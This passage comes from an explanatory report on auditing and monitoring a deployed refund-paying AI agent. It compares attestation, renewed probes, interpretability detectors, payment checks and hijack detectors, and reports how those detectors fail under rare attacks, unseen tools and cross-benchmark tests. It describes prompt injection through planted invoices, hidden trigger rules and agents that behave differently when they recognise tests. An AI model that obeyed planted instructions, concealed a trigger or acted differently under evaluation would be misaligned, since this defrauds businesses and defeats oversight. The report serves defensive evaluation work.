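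As with the probes, none of this helps with a weakness the agent already had in January.

### An audit result tied to the running software

*Property-based attestation* is meant to prove something about how a program behaves, as well as which program it is. This is difficult when the program is a trade secret, because the shop can't inspect the provider's weights and has to trust the provider's claim that a particular hash belongs to the version that passed an audit.

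Imamura proposes to remove the need for that trust in four steps:

1. The provider loads its secret file into an audit program running in a trusted execution environment.
2. The audit program computes the file's hash and runs a stated set of tests.
3. The hardware signs a certificate containing the hash, the test settings and the results.
4. When the shop later receives a signed report from the running system, it checks that the hash in the report matches the one in the certificate.

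The audit program is public, so the shop can check what it does, but the provider's file stays secret. For software that must be built from source code, a second certificate links the audited source to the finished program.

For a language model, the tests could be a benchmark of resistance to prompt injection. The shop would then know that the weights used to answer its customers are the ones that got a certain score. Imamura only sketches this use. The working prototype ran a security scanner on a Python script and produced a signed certificate, but did not carry out the later check against a running system. An earlier proposal, *Attestable Audits* (2025), would run AI safety benchmarks in the same kind of hardware. It acknowledges that the method still depends on the hardware's makers.

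A certificate's value depends on the audit behind it. Imamura contrasts formal proofs with *fuzzing*, in which a tester runs a program on many generated inputs. A proof can establish that a property always holds under its stated assumptions, whereas a clean fuzzing result shows only that no failure occurred during the test. A benchmark of 500 prompts is like fuzzing in this respect, so it has the same blind spots as any other probe suite, even when it runs on secure hardware.

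Nobody can currently prove much about how a large language model will respond to every possible email. But the refund tool is ordinary software, so the shop could ask for a proof that it never pays a refund without a matching order or for more than the order's price. This limit would stop the invoice rule from causing false invoices to be paid through that tool. It would also restrict attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the tool would reject any payment outside the limit, whatever the agent had been persuaded to request. Fraudsters could still get undeserved refunds on real orders.

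The provider also chooses which certificates to show. If a weak model has a 10% chance of passing any one audit and the provider runs 20 independent audits, the model has an 88% chance of passing at least one, and the provider can show that result and withhold the others. Imamura therefore advises customers to specify the audit they require. They should also check its date, because the certificates are designed for reuse and become invalid only if the hardware maker withdraws its trust in the version that produced them. A January certificate could still be valid in June even though it covers none of the attacks discovered since.

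Cryptographers can also use *zero-knowledge proofs* to prove statements about secret data without special hardware. But these proofs take more computing resources as the computation becomes more complex, and Imamura considers them impractical for heavy audits.

### New probes and continuing attacks

If the shop keeps attacking its own agent and collecting attacks reported elsewhere, it eventually learns about new attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a common pattern in which someone discovers a jailbreak, people share it online, and many others then use it. A team that follows these discussions may be able to test an attack before most fraudsters use it, though probably after the first few have.

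The delay can still be long. If June's fraudster keeps the wording private for three weeks and the shop collects new attacks once a month, the shop will take about five weeks on average to test that wording, and the agent will keep paying in the meantime.

A new probe also needs a new baseline. The shop has no January answer to June's email, so it cannot tell from its records whether the agent would have paid then. Recording today's answer would make the faulty response the baseline, so the team has to get the weakness repaired first and then record a refusal. After that, the probe can detect whether the weakness returns, but it measures drift since the repair, not since January. If the provider still offers the January version, the team can send it the same email to find out whether the weakness was already there or came with a later update.

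The shop should add new probes but keep the old ones, or it will lose the comparison with January. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that security benchmarks should work like a consumer price index, with a representative basket of tasks that changes as the systems and threats change. A statistics office can price its old and new baskets in the same month to avoid mistaking a change of basket for a change in prices. The shop can run its old and new suites in the same week for the same reason.

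Probes also lose value over time. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) says that fixed safety benchmarks gradually stop distinguishing safer models from less safe ones because new models exploit them. Fixed categories also leave out harms that only later laws address. The paper's remedy is an automated process that monitors new regulation, adds categories, and rewrites old prompts. The shop has a similar problem when its returns policy changes, because some probes then test a rule that no longer exists.

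Measured results on renewal come mainly from filters, not probe suites. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports on a *guardrail* made by the company Sangfor, a small model that screens a larger model's inputs and outputs. An automated process has led the guardrail's updates since April 2026, and over two months it delivered 14 of 15 new threat scenarios on its own. The updated guardrail, which has 1.7 billion parameters, outperformed fixed guardrails with up to 9 billion on six emerging threats and kept its general screening ability.

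These are the maker's own figures. They are evidence that renewal helps a filter against the threats it was renewed for, but they don't show how quickly a renewed probe suite would find a new attack. They also suggest how often renewal may be needed. At a rate of fifteen scenarios in two months, a shop that renews its suite monthly would be seven or eight behind by the end of each month.

If a person needs two minutes to judge each new answer, 500 fresh probes a week take almost 17 hours. *JailbreaksOverTime* describes human labelling as expensive and proposes that a jailbreak detector label its own new training data. That would save work, but if the detector labelled a new attack as harmless, training on that label could reinforce the error.

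Renewing the probes may be worth the work for the invoice rule. As calculated earlier, 500 fresh random probes a week have a 93% chance of including the dangerous format within a year, against 4.9% for the fixed suite. Renewal doesn't solve the problem of an agent that recognises tests, because it may recognise the new probes too.

### Looking inside the model

An investigator with access to the model's internals can look for a hidden behaviour without waiting for an answer that reveals it. Srivastava tries to calculate how much this access helps in estimating an agent's risk, or average loss per email. Srivastava assumes that the investigator has a detector that reads the model's internal activity and flags emails containing the trigger.

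Suppose the detector flags 90% of emails with the trigger and ignores 90% of those without it. Its quality, γ, is the sum of these two rates minus 1, so γ = 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. A detector that flagged emails at random would have a γ of 0.

The known error rates make it possible to correct the detector's count. If it flags 26% of customers' emails, the estimated share with the trigger is

(0.26 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 20%

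The investigator then estimates the average loss separately for emails with and without the trigger, and combines the two. To get within ε_R of the true risk, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, Srivastava's theorem requires

m ≥ 18/(γ²ε_R²) · ln(12/η)

Here ε_R is the acceptable error, not the rarity of the trigger. With γ = 0.8 and both ε_R and η at 0.05, the first part of the formula is 11,250 and the logarithm is 5.48, so m is about 61,700. The investigator needs that many test inputs and the same number of random emails from real use, which the shop would take a month to receive.

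The investigator has a detector and a sample of real emails, whereas Srivastava's outside tester saw only test inputs. The investigator's method looks much better, because m does not depend on how rare the trigger is among the test inputs, but the improvement could come from the detector, the emails or both. Giving the outside tester the real emails but no detector would help show which matters.

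If someone judges the agent's answers to m random real emails, the average loss in the sample is itself an estimate of the risk. Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava uses in his own proof, gives the number needed:

m ≥ ln(2/η)/(2ε_R²) = 3.69/0.005 = 738

The whole improvement therefore comes from sampling real use. Judging 738 real answers, without access to internals, gives the same accuracy that the theorem guarantees for 61,700 emails with a detector.

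The detector might still be useful if nobody could judge the real answers, for example because the emails were private. The losses would then have to be estimated from the test inputs. But if one test input in 10,000 contains the trigger, 61,700 test inputs would include only about six that do, so the estimated loss on emails with the trigger would be based on about six answers. The proof doesn't account for this because it counts every test input as evidence about both kinds of email.

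The theorem's formula for correcting the losses for the detector's mistakes is also wrong, because it ignores how many emails are in the flagged and unflagged groups. If a fifth of emails contain the trigger, each of those causes a loss of 1, and the others cause none, the true risk is 0.20. With the detector described above, Srivastava's formula gives 0.11, even with unlimited data and losses measured on real mail. The error of 0.09 is larger than the guaranteed maximum of 0.05, so the bound does not hold as stated.

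Samples of real mail also go out of date. Srivastava notes that using a substitute for current mail can add an error as large as the difference between the two. If fraudsters' share of the mail has risen from almost nothing to 20% since the shop took its sample, the estimate could be wrong by another 0.20.

A detector is more clearly useful for choosing which emails to read. If one email in 10,000 contains an invoice in the dangerous format, someone would have to read about 10,000 emails to find one. Reading only the flagged emails would reduce that to about 1,000, with a 10% chance of missing the invoice. This requires a working detector, and nobody can test a detector on a hidden behaviour before finding an example of it.

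Access to internals also helped investigators find a hidden aim and study evaluation awareness in the experiments described earlier, but the shop can't run such experiments on a provider's secret model. Such access may help testers find weaknesses sooner, but they can't use it to predict every attack that people will invent next year.

### Monitoring the agent's real work

Live monitoring examines what the agent does for customers. For example, the accounts department could compare each day's payments with the orders. The first false invoice the agent paid would show up that evening, however rare the format. The shop would lose one payment, or none if it held payments until after the comparison.

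The same records can reveal a new attack through its effects, such as the jump in refunds after June's fraud. Because they come from real customers, they also cover an agent that behaves differently when probed. But a rise in refunds might have a different cause, such as a faulty batch of kettles. The fixed probes help distinguish these explanations because they use the same questions every week.

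Monitoring software can also act on what it finds. The system that Li and colleagues built for supercomputers typically detected a violation in less than a second. Depending on how severe the violation is, the system can slow the agent down, withdraw its access to files, suspend it or shut it down.

Rules such as "no payment without an order" catch only violations that someone has anticipated. Researchers have therefore trained detectors to recognise hijacked agents from records of their actions. In *AgentDrift* (2026), Pinjari and Saint-Germain published 12,536 synthetic records of agents working with email, banking, websites, computer code and medical data. "Drift" here means an agent turning away from its task after reading a planted instruction, not a change since a baseline.

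Each of the 71,024 steps in these records has one of four labels: normal, the point where the planted instruction enters, an action that serves the attacker, or an instruction that the agent resisted. The attack succeeds in 5,536 records, and the agent resists it in 1,500. Another 1,500 contain legitimate material that looks like an attack, such as a security warning. A language model that checked the labels mistook such material for attacks, so the researchers also reviewed 1,200 records by hand.

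*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a small detector on this collection. The detector converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and records whether the agent sent anything to someone outside the user's known contacts. It then uses the whole sequence to predict whether an attack succeeded and to label each step.

On test records with tasks not seen in training, DriftNet found 763 of 775 successful attacks, or 98.5%. A simpler baseline, which counted surface features such as suspicious words and outside recipients, found 449, or 57.9%. The largest differences were in attacks where the agent obeyed for only a step or two and then returned to its task. DriftNet found 98.6% of these and the baseline found 11.1%. DriftNet also raised fewer false alarms than the baseline, flagging 8 of 525 normal records, 6 of 204 lookalikes and none of the 218 resisted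 attacks.

DriftNet identified exactly where the planted instruction entered in 98.7% of the attacked records. The shop would then know which actions to reverse and which email to distrust. But DriftNet reads logs, so it cannot stop a payment before the agent makes it. June's fraud may also be harder to recognise than these attacks, because the money goes to a customer the shop already knows.

A single language model wrote all the records, and they contain regularities that a detector can exploit. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that looking up the fictional user's identity was enough to classify 86% of the records correctly. DriftNet's results are therefore good evidence that it can detect attacks in this collection, but much weaker evidence that it could do so with a real agent.

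### Rare attacks, new tools and other benchmarks

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) tests how well such detectors work under less favourable conditions. In the eleven earlier evaluations it reviews, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. A real company is likely to see a far smaller share.

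They measured each detector by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. One detector, which used the names of the agent's tools and general features of its behaviour, scored 0.879. At its alarm threshold, it caught 77.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19.2% of clean sessions.

Suppose 2% of the shop's 2,000 daily emails were successful attacks. This detector would catch about 31 of the 40 attacks and raise about 376 false alarms, so 7.6% of its alerts would be genuine. That share would be 11.7% if all the clean sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all lookalikes. If only one session in a thousand were an attack, 0.4% of alerts would be genuine.

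DriftNet's published error rates are much better. The same calculation gives a share of about 58% at a 2% attack rate, using the mix of clean records in DriftNet's own test. That figure still assumes DriftNet works as well on the shop's mail as it did on the synthetic records.

False alarms take time to investigate. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports on a 2026 survey by the security company Abnormal AI, in which just over half of respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly. Nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at keeping baselines of normal agent behaviour. Many of the anomalies were unrelated to AI agents, and Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, a team that needed close to four hours per alert could not handle 400 alerts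 a day.

Adding new tools to an agent can also make a detector less accurate. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some tools to imitate ones that a detector had not seen in training. A detector that used the sequence of tool calls scored 0.936 when all the tools were known and 0.674 when none were, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A simpler detector that ignored tool names stayed at 0.830. The detectors that had scored higher with known tools lost their advantage over it once about half the tools were new.

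Much of this failure was avoidable. When the researchers trained the sequence detector with a fifth of the tool names hidden, it scored 0.794 when every tool was unknown, and its false-alarm rate never exceeded 7.0%, however many names were hidden. If the shop expects to give its agent new tools, such as one that issues vouchers, it should ask for this kind of training.

Detectors did worse when moved to another benchmark. The researchers trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with recorded runs of real models. All five scored between 0.473 and 0.520, no better than guessing. One was a reconstruction of DriftNet, whose code had not been published. It scored 0.998 on AgentDrift and 0.481 on AgentDojo. The same kinds of detector scored between 0.741 and 0.996 on unseen AgentDojo tasks when trained on that benchmark, so AgentDojo was not impossibly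 hard.

The detectors had probably learned patterns left by how each collection was made. In AgentDrift, for instance, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the normal training records but only 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in nearly every successful attack and in no clean run. A detector can do very well on such data without learning to recognise a hijacked agent.

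AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did work on both benchmarks. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. It needs no training on examples of attacks. On AgentDojo it scored 0.930 with an open Llama model and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Meta had already evaluated the instructions on AgentDojo, so these scores may be somewhat too high.

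Good ranking did not prevent false alarms here either. With the Llama model, AlignmentCheck's own decision rule flagged 90.0% of successful attacks and 17.3% of clean runs. At a 2% attack rate, only 9.6% of its alerts would be genuine. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of genuine alerts would be 32.0% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift.

The study used only two benchmarks, and AgentDojo supplied just 392 clean runs. None of the attackers adapted to the detectors, so the detectors would probably do worse against a determined fraudster. DriftNet itself may also perform differently from the reconstruction that the study tested. But the findings are still a strong reason not to rely on a detector's published score. The shop should first run any detector on its own records, count the false alarms, and check that it catches some staged attacks.

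### Which measure covers which case

The shop can renew its probes and monitor payments by itself, but it needs the provider's help for attestation and access to internals. The table compares these measures with the fixed suite for the four cases in the running example.

| Measure | Swapped model | Hidden invoice rule | New attack on an unchanged agent | Agent that treats probes differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
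| Fixed probes | Usually detected | Missed unless a probe has the format | Not detected | Not detected |
| Cryptographic attestation | Detected | Detected if added after approval to a measured part | Not detected | Detects a separate system for probes if customers' emails must reach the attested one, but not a model that recognises tests |
| Property-based attestation | Detected | Detected as a change; an audit may also find it in ordinary code | Not detected, but a proven limit on payments can reduce the loss | Same as cryptographic attestation |
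| Renewed probes and red-teaming | Detected if the old probes stay in use | 93% chance of a hit within a year with 500 fresh random probes a week | Detected after a delay | Not detected if the agent also recognises the new probes |
| Access to internals | Detected by comparing the weights | Possible with a working detector | May help testers find it sooner | Can reveal that the model recognises a test |
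| Live monitoring | Detected if results for customers change enough | Detected after the first false payment, if someone checks payments against orders | Detected once its effects look unusual | Unaffected, because it uses real mail |
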